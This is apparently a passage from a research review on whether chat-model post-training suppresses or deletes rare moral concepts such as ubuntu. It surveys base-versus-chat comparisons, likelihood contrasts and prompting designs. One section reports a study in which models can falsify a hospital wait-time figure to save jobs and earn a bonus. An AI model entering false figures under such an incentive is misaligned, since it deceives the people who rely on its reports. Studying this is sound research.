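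The comparison is slightly uneven because the commenters read the original posts, while the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten. Reddit commenters also don't represent people who live by ubuntu, and the value labels are too broad to identify ubuntu. Harmony, which is central to Metz's account of ubuntu, made up 5.9% of the models' mentions and 3.8% of the human ones. This doesn't show that the models use ubuntu more than people do, because advice such as "Keep the peace at home" could count as harmony without any idea of a shared life.

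Even if the model uses the concept clearly less often than people do, that doesn't prove the model is at fault. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target, compared with an alternative output that does less to reproduce some undesirable social or historical pattern. The output must also be one that ought to reflect the missing knowledge. To call the Durban answer an erasure, a critic would therefore have to write the better answer, name the pattern, such as the neglect of African moral thought, and explain why a general assistant's answer ought to reflect that knowledge.

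Under this definition, an answer can de-emphasise information by leaving it out or by stressing something else. The two are worth counting separately. One answer may omit ubuntu, while another mentions it in a single sentence after five paragraphs on budgeting. A yes-or-no score would pass the second answer, though the man might take the same advice from both.

Liu and colleagues study what a system outputs and exclude work on deliberately removing information from a model's weights. A model can therefore "erase" ubuntu in their sense even if the concept remains intact in its weights.

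### Moral vocabulary without the usual advice

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons of unprompted advice. It covers 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, each paired with its highest-voted substantial comment. Four inexpensive models (Ministral 8B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) received the text of each post with no title or instructions, so their answers show what they do by default.

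The models used diagnostic terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. On the forum, commenters usually follow such a diagnosis with an instruction. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan, whereas GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. Across all the posts, commenters used about five phrases that permit or urge action for every one that affirms feelings or worth, while the models used about one action phrase for every four affirming ones.

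Van Nuenen measured advice to leave by counting words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run", then dividing by the combined count of those words and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". On 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used leaving language, the top comments scored 0.87. Gemini scored 0.57, DeepSeek 0.56, GPT-4.1-nano 0.37 and Ministral 0.34, an average of roughly half the human figure. On 891 posts that all four models classed as involving harm, they still averaged 0.39 against the commenters' 0.64, so a failure to recognise harm does not fully explain the gap.

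This ratio is based on word counts, so it can differ from the share of answers that recommend leaving. "Leave tonight, and communicate with your sister about where to stay" recommends leaving but would score only a third. Still, the word counts capture a real difference. Two people compared 50 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, both saw a clear difference in how strongly the answers favoured leaving, and they agreed on its direction every time.

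The results give weaker support to Van Nuenen's further claim that the models hold back most where the community is most certain. The gap between the human and model scores widens from about 0.28 over all posts to 0.41 on the 153, but the models' average is about half the human figure in both sets. Choosing the 153 posts because their comments used leaving language also raises the human score.

The more useful result for testing moral concepts is that a model can keep a community's moral vocabulary without drawing the conclusions the community usually draws with it. A model might likewise describe the Durban family as deeply connected and then advise the man as if he were on his own. Dropping the forum's usual conclusion may not be a fault. Van Nuenen points out that votes reward blunt, confident comments, and that strangers who urge someone to leave have heard only one side and can't check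 that leaving is possible.

The study also does not show that post-training caused the difference, because it included no base models. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most plausible cause but does not rule out the training data. In a follow-up on 500 posts, telling the models to answer like one of the forum's commenters closed 38% of the gap in advice to leave. This suggests that the models could supply some of the missing directness when asked, though the instruction also made their language even more validating compared with the forum's.

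The same uncertainty affects *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), in which 21 models rated how wrong various acts were. On average, they judged disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity less harshly than a representative sample of Americans did. Post-training could explain why models from the same company tended to resemble one another, but companies also choose their own pretraining data. Kirgis therefore leaves the cause open.

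### Advice across countries and languages

Jeripity Venkata's audit tested for a broader lean towards individualism. It put its ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries, and compared the scores of 840 answers with each country's results in the World Values Survey. On the five-point scale, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist.

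These gaps depend on how the audit converts survey answers to the five-point scale, and the conversion looks unsound. It gives Japan exactly 5.00 on attitudes to divorce and Nigeria exactly 1.00. According to the paper, such values mean a country's average lies at the end of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent to have chosen the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion stretched the differences between countries, which would exaggerate the gap for Nigeria and could have produced the reversal for Japan.

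The raw scores avoid this problem. With English prompts and no country named, the answers averaged 4.23, well towards the individualist end. However, that figure comes from two AI judges whose scores correlated at only 0.575. It also doesn't measure whether ubuntu was present, since advice that a daughter should obey her father counts as collectivist too.

Asking a model in another language doesn't reliably bring out another moral tradition. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and found that the models' verdicts often differed by language, but the reasoning behind them varied less. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, was the leading framework in five of the six languages, with a share of 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, it was duty-based ethics.

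The analysis of frameworks covers one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and another model judged its answers. Some of the convergence may also come from the questions, since many of the prompts name an ethical theory and one describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The judge had to divide each answer among ten frameworks, which include care ethics and social contract theory but neither ubuntu nor Confucian ethics. Farid and colleagues had an expert check 40 of the judge's results, and the scores were close, but the expert used the same ten frameworks. If a model reasoned from ubuntu in every answer, the judge would still score its answers as some mixture of the ten.

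## Comparing the chat model with its base model

The next step is to give the same dilemmas to the base model. Only a higher rate in the base model would suggest that post-training caused the chat model's low count.

With 500 answers from each model, ten uses by the base model and none by the chat model would be good evidence of a drop. If the two models had the same rate, all ten uses would come from the base model only about once in 1,000 tries. Ten uses against five would be weak evidence, since chance alone would give the base model at least ten of the fifteen uses about 15% of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if the uses clustered within particular dilemmas.

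The comparison should use the last checkpoint before post-training. Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, pretrain in more than one stage. If researchers used an earlier checkpoint, they could wrongly attribute to post-training a concept that weakened late in pretraining.

### Giving both models the same task

If the tester types in the Durban question and the base model continues with a second reader's letter, the missing ubuntu means nothing.

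One remedy is to turn the question into the start of a document that would naturally contain an answer. The man's question becomes a letter to an advice column, followed by "The columnist replies", and both models continue from there. A base model imitates the text it is given, so the choice of publication would steer its answer, toward ubuntu for a Durban newspaper or budgets for an American business magazine.

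Few-shot examples, which are complete question-and-answer pairs placed before the real question, give the tester more control by showing the base model that an answer should follow and roughly how long it should be. They can also influence which values its answer expresses. If two examples both recommend a monthly budget, the model's answer probably will too. Examples about removing a stain or choosing a bicycle are safer, and the tester should repeat the test with different examples.

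The tester can also skip generation and measure how probable each model finds a fixed passage, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Comparing the probabilities that the two models give to a written passage requires no sampling, so it can detect a framing too rare to count in samples. But a lower probability for an ubuntu passage in the chat model isn't enough to show suppression, because post-training makes models worse in general at predicting what people say and do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments to measure the probability that models gave to the actual responses of 208,021 participants. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison.

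The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues also found that the models' top choice matched people's choices less often after post-training, which suggests that the loss didn't arise simply because the models put more of their probability on a single response.

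The tester therefore needs a contrast. For each dilemma, someone writes two answers of the same length and style, one that reasons from ubuntu (u) and one that reasons from budgets and boundaries (b). The quantity of interest is how post-training changes the difference between their scores:

D = [log π_chat(u | x) − log π_chat(b | x)] − [log π_base(u | x) − log π_base(b | x)]

Any general drop in the probability the chat model gives to human-written text affects both answers, so it largely cancels out of D. Under the reweighting formula for preference tuning, Z also cancels, and D equals −βΔ. Suppose the ubuntu answer's log-probability falls by 12 and the budget answer's by 9. Then D is −3. If other ubuntu answers shifted by the same amount, a framing used in 2% of answers would fall to 0.1%.

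One pair of answers is weak evidence because D also reflects any other difference between them, such as a warmer tone. The tester needs many pairs, preferably by several writers. The formula doesn't describe SFT, so D for a complete post-training pipeline is a measured shift and can't be read as a reward gap.

### When the shared format misreads the chat model

A format that suits the base model may distort the chat model's behavior. Developers train a chat model with a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. The base model has no template, so a comparison in plain text tests the chat model outside the format used in its post-training.

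Reblitz-Richardson (2026) encountered this problem in *Principled Under Pressure* while testing whether models act against their own moral judgement. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires a figure below 30. The model can enter 38, enter 29 or ask for an extension. In one version it plays Dana, and in another it picks the option that Dana should choose. The score is the probability that the model picks the rule-breaking option in the first version, minus the probability that it picks that option in the second.

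To include the base model, Reblitz-Richardson wrote the scenarios as plain text and measured the probabilities of the option letters. The base model put at least half its probability on those letters in 359 of 397 scenarios, but OLMo 3's finished chat model did so in only 242. The format also reversed a result on 310 scenarios with the incentive removed, where the checkpoint after SFT scored −0.019 in plain text and +0.033 in its own template. The plain-text score alone would suggest that this model was more cautious when acting than when judging, but in its normal format it was less cautious. Reblitz-Richardson therefore presents the base model's score as a description, "not a validated before-and-after comparison".

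To measure how the chat template affects use of the concept of ubuntu, researchers should run the chat model both with the template and in plain text. If the model uses the concept in 0.1% of answers with the template but 1.5% in plain text, most of the apparent loss depends on the template. That would also be evidence against deletion, since the same weights still produce the concept without the template.

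Two other designs avoid the mismatch. The tester can follow one model through successive post-training checkpoints, using the same template each time. This can't show what SFT did to the base model, but it allows a fair comparison of the later stages. Or the tester can compare two chat models that different developers built from the same base model. Any difference between them must come from post-training, even if nobody tests the base model.

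Reblitz-Richardson made the second comparison with two descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how much an incentive widened the gap between acting and judging. The incentive widened the gap by 0.028 in Meta's chat model and by 0.001 in Tulu 3. The difference of 0.027 has a 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.037, so the post-training recipe mattered, but the comparison can't show whether Meta's recipe added the effect or Tulu 3's removed it. The same design would show a recipe's influence if one descendant used the concept of ubuntu twenty times as often as the other. It would miss a loss that both recipes caused equally.

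If the test finds no difference between the models, we also need to check that it could have detected one. Reblitz-Richardson ordered each chat model to break the rule, and the probability of breaking it rose by 0.50 to 0.62. The equivalent check here is to ask openly for ubuntu in the prompt. If neither model's score changes, the scoring method may be at fault, and the lack of difference between the models means little.

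### Counting losses question by question

An average score can hide a deletion, because a chat model might lose the concept of ubuntu, improve on questions about promises and still get the same score as its base model on a test of moral reasoning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models question by question. It defines forgetting as answering a question correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and counts these cases separately from changes from wrong to right.

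On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If a is the share of correct answers, then (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all answers are correct by luck. They estimate the forgetting that guessing would produce as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

and subtract it from the observed count, stopping at zero. Suppose that on a test with four options, 15% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The estimated chance share is 2%, which leaves forgetting of 13%, larger than the ten-point fall in the average.

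The correction is probably too small. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions answers about 73% of them reliably and picks at random on the other 27%. If the unchanged model picks again at random on those, 5% of all its answers will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3% because it applies the same error rate to lucky answers as to all others, although a random pick is wrong three times in four. Running the base model twice on the same questions and counting the changed answers would check this directly.

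That check matters even more for free answers. If the base model uses ubuntu in 2% of its answers, about 98% of the dilemmas it answered with ubuntu in the first run will get an answer without it in the second. Counting question by question suits tests that the base model usually passes, such as those where the prompt asks for ubuntu. For unprompted use, it is better to compare rates over many answers or use the likelihood contrast.

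Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. They gave base models a few examples purely to teach the answer format. The results differ by stage:

| Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in most subjects | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
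| Reasoning training from a base model | Generally low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | Many, especially in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from a chat model, little data | Few | Few |
| Reasoning training from a chat model, much data | Varies by model | Varies by model |

The peaks in losses on culture questions are the results most relevant to ubuntu, and they are a reason not to infer from good overall scores that cultural knowledge is safe. They don't establish that post-training deleted the knowledge because, as Harmon and colleagues point out, the measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. For example, some models trained on code lost marks because they answered with a number where the test wanted the letter beside it. The gains may not reflect new knowledge either, since instruction tuning often lets a model use what it already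 knew in response to a plainer prompt.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If post-training removes little from a model, that may be because it changes little beyond the style of the answers, as the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to the 2023 LIMA paper, which showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction-following assistant.

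A later method, URIAL, did not change the model's weights. It put a short description of a good assistant and a few sample exchanges before the question, and the base model then answered much as an assistant would. If a prompt alone can produce an ability, the base model must already have most of what the ability requires.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied what happens to the variety of a base model's answers after post-training. They gave Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base and chat models 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, many from online forums. For each chat answer, they sampled five base answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and whether the chat answer covered its content. Base answers that contained something missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful.

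The chat answers were also longer, about eleven times as long on the disputed topics. More of them presented both sides where the base model had said yes or no. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out several reasonable views. Such a change would lower the diversity scores from studies of Olmo 3 and similar models even if no useful content disappeared.

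The researchers then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model through prompting alone. Their best prompt contained sample answers by the chat model and a summary of the answer to be imitated. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, while two answers by the chat model overlapped by 0.34. On disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The base model could evidently write such answers, but it is less clear whether it would have produced their content without the summary, which supplied much of it.

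### Where the hypothesis falls short

The first objection is that models keep improving long after they learn the style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples and found that performance rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. If b were 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

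Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the problems on a mathematics test, and the other model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to the same problems in 84.4% of cases. A judge that rewards a good assistant's manner can miss a large difference in ability, so some of the early support for the hypothesis is weaker than it looked because it relied on such comparisons. They also introduced 100 news events from after the model's pretraining and report that prior training in reasoning helped it learn and use them, which shows that a model can gain knowledge after pretraining.

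Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They froze a Llama 2 base model except for its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. This training can change which words the model picks but not the computation in earlier layers. The altered model reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on tests of harmful and toxic output, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, it calculated a bakery bill using the same step-by-step format as the chat model but got the total wrong.

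The 58% figure depends on counting only last-layer changes as superficial. That choice shows how vague the original claim is, because the claim doesn't define knowledge or how much training is too much to be superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "knowledge" with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

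C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and its length is measured in bits. On this reading, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

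This partly answers the first objection. A model can reach a good score with little added information and still need far more for the last few points, so continued improvement doesn't refute the restated hypothesis. The paper also responds to Chen and colleagues, showing that retraining the last layer gives neither the shortest programs nor the best scores, and argues that "superficial" need not be reserved for that layer.

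The restatement is also harder to disprove. It sets no limit on how long a short program may be, and a single failure can't refute its claim that "many" tasks behave this way. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can report only the shortest program they found.

The definition is still useful for a single concept. For example, the task could be to apply ubuntu correctly to new family dilemmas. If "consider this as my grandmother in KwaMashu would" is enough, very little information had to come from outside the model. If the prompt has to explain shared identity, goodwill and how duties grow with a person's means, much of the ubuntu in the answer came from the prompt. A tester could compare the shortest prompts that work for the base and chat models. A longer one for the chat model would suggest that post-training made the concept harder to elicit.

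Vergara-Browne and colleagues found the opposite change on mathematics and instruction following. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas the post-trained model hardly improved beyond 10,000 bits. This may be partly because its post-training included training data for both tests. Developers train assistants in mathematics because they want them to be good at it, but they have no comparable reason to make ubuntu easier to reach.

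### Whether it covers rare concepts

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from. It would still be true if a model learned everything it knows in pretraining and then lost some of it in post-training. The main objections to the hypothesis don't settle whether post-training deletes concepts, because they concern what post-training adds. For example, mathematics scores that keep rising with more post-training examples don't show whether the model still has the concept of ubuntu.

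Much of the evidence for the hypothesis also comes from light training, which is the least likely to delete anything. LIMA used 1,000 examples, and URIAL changed no weights. Commercial assistants get far more training, and Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training had small effects on a chat model with little data but unpredictable effects with a lot.

Lake and colleagues' finding that chat answers omit little of value is the most relevant, but their design could easily miss a rare framing. If 2% of answers used ubuntu, five samples would usually include none of them. GPT-4 would then rate the helpfulness of any that did appear. If it undervalued ubuntu, as a typical rater might, the loss of those answers would be counted as the removal of unhelpful ones. Lake and colleagues warn that their results don't show that models handle diverse viewpoints well in general, and that they didn't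 analyze views missing from the base model.

Pooling could make a rare concept more or less visible. If each chat answer combined the content of five randomly chosen base answers, a framing found in 2% of base answers would appear in about 10% of chat answers. But an assistant that listed only the five most common considerations would never mention ubuntu, however many base answers it drew on. Pooling alone therefore can't explain a fall from 2% to 0.1%, and something must also be selecting against the concept. Such a fall is more striking because the chat model's answers are longer and have more room to mention ubuntu.

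In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) provide evidence that preference tuning reduces another kind of variety, the differences among the people a model simulates. They had 7-billion-parameter models simulate groups of people and asked which colours go with a word, or which of two animals or politicians is more like a third. They measured whether the simulated people differed from one another consistently, as real people do. In general, no model matched human diversity, and the preference-tuned models were usually less diverse than the versions they were paired with.

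Murthy and colleagues mostly compared fine-tuned models with models that had also been through preference tuning. They left out the results for Llama 2, the only true base model, because it gave so many unusable answers. Their study is therefore evidence about preference tuning rather than the full difference between base and chat models, and it tested domains far from morality. A model whose simulated people agree on what politicians have in common might still apply ubuntu well when asked.

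A base model can also answer poorly despite having a good deal of moral knowledge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four base models on short moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With an ordinary prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did little better than guessing, and the chat versions of all four models did better than their base versions. These results alone do not show that post-training taught the models moral judgement.

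Alizadeh and colleagues then used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no correct answers from people. It starts with a few random true-or-false labels, then repeatedly changes and adds labels. It favours sets of labels in which the base model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalises contradictions. Every base model reached at least 81% accuracy with this method, higher than the chat models reached with ordinary prompts. The accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions from another benchmark, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

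These results show that base models contain much of common moral opinion, but the results don't extend easily to rare concepts. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the concept is already prominent in the base model. The method searches for one coherent way of labelling all the examples. On a set of dilemmas about family money, it would probably find the most common view, even if the model could also label every case consistently according to ubuntu. The second benchmark relied on annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain and excluded items on which they disagreed, so high accuracy on it means agreement with a majority of those annotators.

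The jump from near-guessing to 81% is still a reason not to read too much into a concept's absence from a base model's output. If the base model never mentions ubuntu in 500 continuations of the advice column, it may never have learned the concept, or it may need a better prompt. Before concluding that post-training had nothing to delete, the tester should give the base model at least as much help as the chat model gets.

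## Asking for the concept with increasing amounts of help

Suppose the chat model used ubuntu in none of 500 answers and the base model used it in ten. The next step is to give the chat model the same dilemmas again, with more help each time, and record the smallest amount of help that gets it to use ubuntu.

| Help | What the tester adds to the Durban question | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|---|
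| Cultural cue | "I live in KwaMashu" | The model connects the concept with the place |
| Local language | Nothing, but the whole question is in Zulu | The model can reach the concept through Zulu |
| Several traditions | "Advise me from six different moral traditions" | The model sees that ubuntu bears on this case |
| Name | "What would ubuntu suggest?" | The word leads the model to the reasoning |
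| Definition | Two sentences that describe ubuntu | The model can apply a description, which it may have just learned |
| Worked examples | Three other dilemmas with answers based on ubuntu | The model can continue a pattern, which it may have just learned |

The prompts up to and including the one that names ubuntu contain none of its reasoning, so success with any of them rules out deletion. A definition or a set of examples supplies some of that reasoning, so success with either needs a control before it counts as evidence against deletion.

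Each prompt should start a new conversation, so that help given in one doesn't affect the answer to the next. The tester should also give the base model the same prompts, to see whether the chat model needs more help. Whether the model needs a cultural cue or the name matters to the man in Durban, who can easily mention where he lives but may not think to ask for a school of philosophy.

### One cultural word

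A very small cultural cue can change a model's answer. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

They measured this effect with about 12,000 two-choice questions on names, cities and customs, using English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. For Turkey, for example, the explicit version of a question was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", while the implicit version was in Turkish and named no country. For most of the seven models, the explicit version raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points, and for one model in Bengali the gap was 68 points. Larger models had smaller gaps, with Llama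 3.1's falling from 37 points at 8 billion parameters to 20 points at 70 billion.

The researchers then put a single word, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul", in front of the implicit question. The gap shrank sharply for every model and language.

This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much the models had failed to recall. One question asked whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul, which nobody can answer without knowing something about the user. Naming the country raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's share of local answers on city questions from 43% to 100%, but only from 75% to 86% on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions that didn't name a country, which seems sensible.

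A cue thus gives the model information about the user as well as helping it retrieve what it has learned. A model that mentions ubuntu only when the prompt says the man lives in KwaMashu may be fitting its advice to him. The tester should also try "I live in Leeds". If that raises the use of ubuntu just as much, the model is responding to the extra personal detail rather than the place.

### When the answer is a stereotype

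Naming the country also changed how the models wrote. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open-ended requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. When the prompt named the country, the answers were more alike, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, more often found them stereotyped. When Gemma 2 wrote in Turkish, its stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 and its score for being faithful to the culture rose from 0.083 to 0.267. Both scores rose in all five languages. This must be partly because an answer with no cultural content can hardly be stereotyped or faithful.

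The stereotypes seem to come partly from how the model is asked. The researchers also calculated the average difference in the model's internal state between prompts that name a country and prompts that don't, and added that difference while the model answered a prompt that didn't name one. In four of the five languages, the answers were less stereotyped than when the prompt named the country. They were also more faithful in four of the five, although some of these differences were small. A crude answer to a cultural cue therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored only a crude version of the culture.

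"In African culture family comes first, so you must pay" still shouldn't count as the concept, because it only appeals to family loyalty. One way to check whether a model is using the concept is to change the facts. Suppose the man is behind on his own rent and a richer uncle lives next door. On Metz's account, the duty grows with what the giver can spare, so the advice should shift towards the uncle. A model working from the stereotype would probably still tell the man to pay.

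Judges can also be too strict. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) points out that in many African communities people's self-worth is closely tied to what they contribute to their family and community. An answer about what paying the fees means for the man's self-respect draws on a recognised part of ubuntu, but a judge checking only for shared identity and goodwill might mistake it for a cliché.

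### Asking in Zulu

A model that reasons from ubuntu in English but not in Zulu may just be bad at Zulu. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, developed a way to separate language skill from access to local knowledge and applied it to about 80 models in 13 locales. They tested each model in both English and the local language, using questions from regional benchmarks that need local knowledge and general questions that don't.

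To compare questions of different difficulty, they fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Each language model gets a separate θ for each kind of question in each language. The researchers then calculated:

knowledge gap = [θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)] − [θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)]

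The second bracket measures how much better or worse the model generally performs in the local language. Subtracting it leaves any advantage of the local language that is specific to local knowledge.

On general questions, the log-odds of a correct answer averaged 0.79 lower in the local language than in English, so switching to English more than doubled the odds. In Telugu and Nepali, the models did somewhat worse in the local language even on local questions (−0.27), and far worse on general ones (−1.22). The difference between these two figures is a knowledge gap of +0.95 in favour of the local language. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and locale.

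Translation may account for some of this advantage. The general questions were first written in English, while the local questions were first written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. Unclear translations would hurt performance in the local language on general questions and in English on local ones, and both effects would widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English versions and kept only the good ones, which should limit the problem.

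All the questions were multiple choice, and none of the 13 languages comes from southern Africa, so these figures don't show what would happen in Zulu. But a tester can easily copy the subtraction by giving the model some unrelated dilemmas, such as one about a broken promise, in both languages. If its moral reasoning in Zulu is just as poor on those dilemmas, its failure on the Durban question isn't evidence about ubuntu. It also helps to have the model both reason and answer in the language of the prompt, as Farid and colleagues did. Otherwise, it may reason in English and translate only the conclusion.

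### Asking for traditions, then for ubuntu by name

Asking for six moral traditions works much like verbalized sampling, because one response then has room for ideas that would be unlikely to appear as the only answer. The prompt should ask what each tradition would advise in this case, since a bare list that includes "ubuntu" shows only that the model knows the word. If the list contains only European philosophy, the tester can ask for ten traditions, but asking for southern African ones comes close to supplying the name.

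When the prompt names the concept, the tester should look for the reasoning behind it, because the model can copy the word from the prompt. Failure here is more worrying than failure with a cultural cue, because the prompt has already identified the concept and shown that the user wants it. But it doesn't show that the concept was deleted, since training towards one side of a value disagreement can reduce prompted use of the other side.

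### Checking whether the definition taught the concept

A prompt can quickly teach a model something new. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026, *KoAGE*) tested 21 models on recent Korean words, including words that appeared only after a model's training data ended. The 13 commercial models correctly defined 11.1% of these later words without help, presumably by working some of them out from their parts. When given one sentence that used the word, they correctly defined 31.2%.

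Kim and colleagues also tested words that a model couldn't define unaided. After seeing one example sentence, the models could define 39.8% of the words from before the training cutoff, but only 25.8% of those from after it. The models could learn from the sentence in both cases, so the 14-point difference may come from older words they had seen in training but couldn't recall without help. The newer words may also have been harder.

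The same comparison works for ubuntu if the tester invents a moral concept that no model can have met, and defines it at the same length. Ubuntu should also get an invented name, so that the model has only the definition to go on. The two definitions might be:

- "Tamlic is the view that people become fully human by sharing their lives with others. The duty to give grows with what the giver can spare and what the other person needs."
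- "Orveth is the view that people repay a gift only by giving to a stranger. The duty to give grows with how recently the giver received help and how few people know."

Tamlic is ubuntu under another name, and orveth is an invented concept used as the control. An answer based on orveth would point out that a cousin is not a stranger and ask who has recently helped the man. If the model applies tamlic correctly in 85% of answers and orveth in 80%, it could have learned nearly everything it needed from the prompt. If the figures are 85% and 40%, training probably helped it apply tamlic. That help might come only from a general familiarity with kinship and generosity, so it is better to use several invented concepts, including some close to familiar ideas.

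The invented names have to be new to the model. In an example from *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), a Llama model had to define an unknown word from a sentence about a well-groomed man, in which a placeholder replaced "groomed". It answered "a type of wug", using a nonsense word that was already in its training data.

The tester can also leave something out of the definition and see whether the model supplies it. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) summarises ubuntu as the view that a person's well-being and success are deeply connected to the community's. That summary doesn't mention that the duty to give depends on what the giver can spare, or that ubuntu includes a preference for deciding by agreement. If the model adds both points, it may have recognised the concept. The tester should also give the task to people who have never heard of ubuntu, because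 some of them may guess the missing parts.

Without controls like these, a model's success after being given a description is hard to interpret. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) steered ten chat models towards or away from 32 values. Its sample prompt describes a value without naming it, telling the model that it is a person who cares about the welfare of people close to them. The researchers later extended the method to Buddhist ethics. They extracted ideas such as non-attachment and impermanence from posts in an online Buddhist community, then built a scale of example texts for ranking the models' answers. The answers moved in the intended direction.

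So chat models can express a non-Western ethic when a prompt calls for it. But the experiment had no invented ethic for comparison, so we can't tell how much the models had stored and how much they took from the prompt. Buddhism also has a much larger written record in English than ubuntu does.

In the main experiments in *VALUEFLOW*, Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved relatively little, especially when the prompt asked them to reject a value, and conformity was hard to shift in either direction. Before concluding that a failure is specific to ubuntu, the tester should therefore check how far the same model moves towards a common value such as fairness. The effect of a description can also wear off. When the researchers described a value only at the start of a 100-question conversation, the answers gradually drifted back towards neutral. The man in Durban might get an answer based on ubuntu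 at first, but only standard budgeting advice by his tenth question.

### Worked examples and overconfident models

With worked examples, the model has to infer from a few cases how someone judges, then judge the next case the same way. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this ability in-context steerability. They distinguish it from using examples to draw out a skill such as translation, where the model already has a good idea of the right answer.

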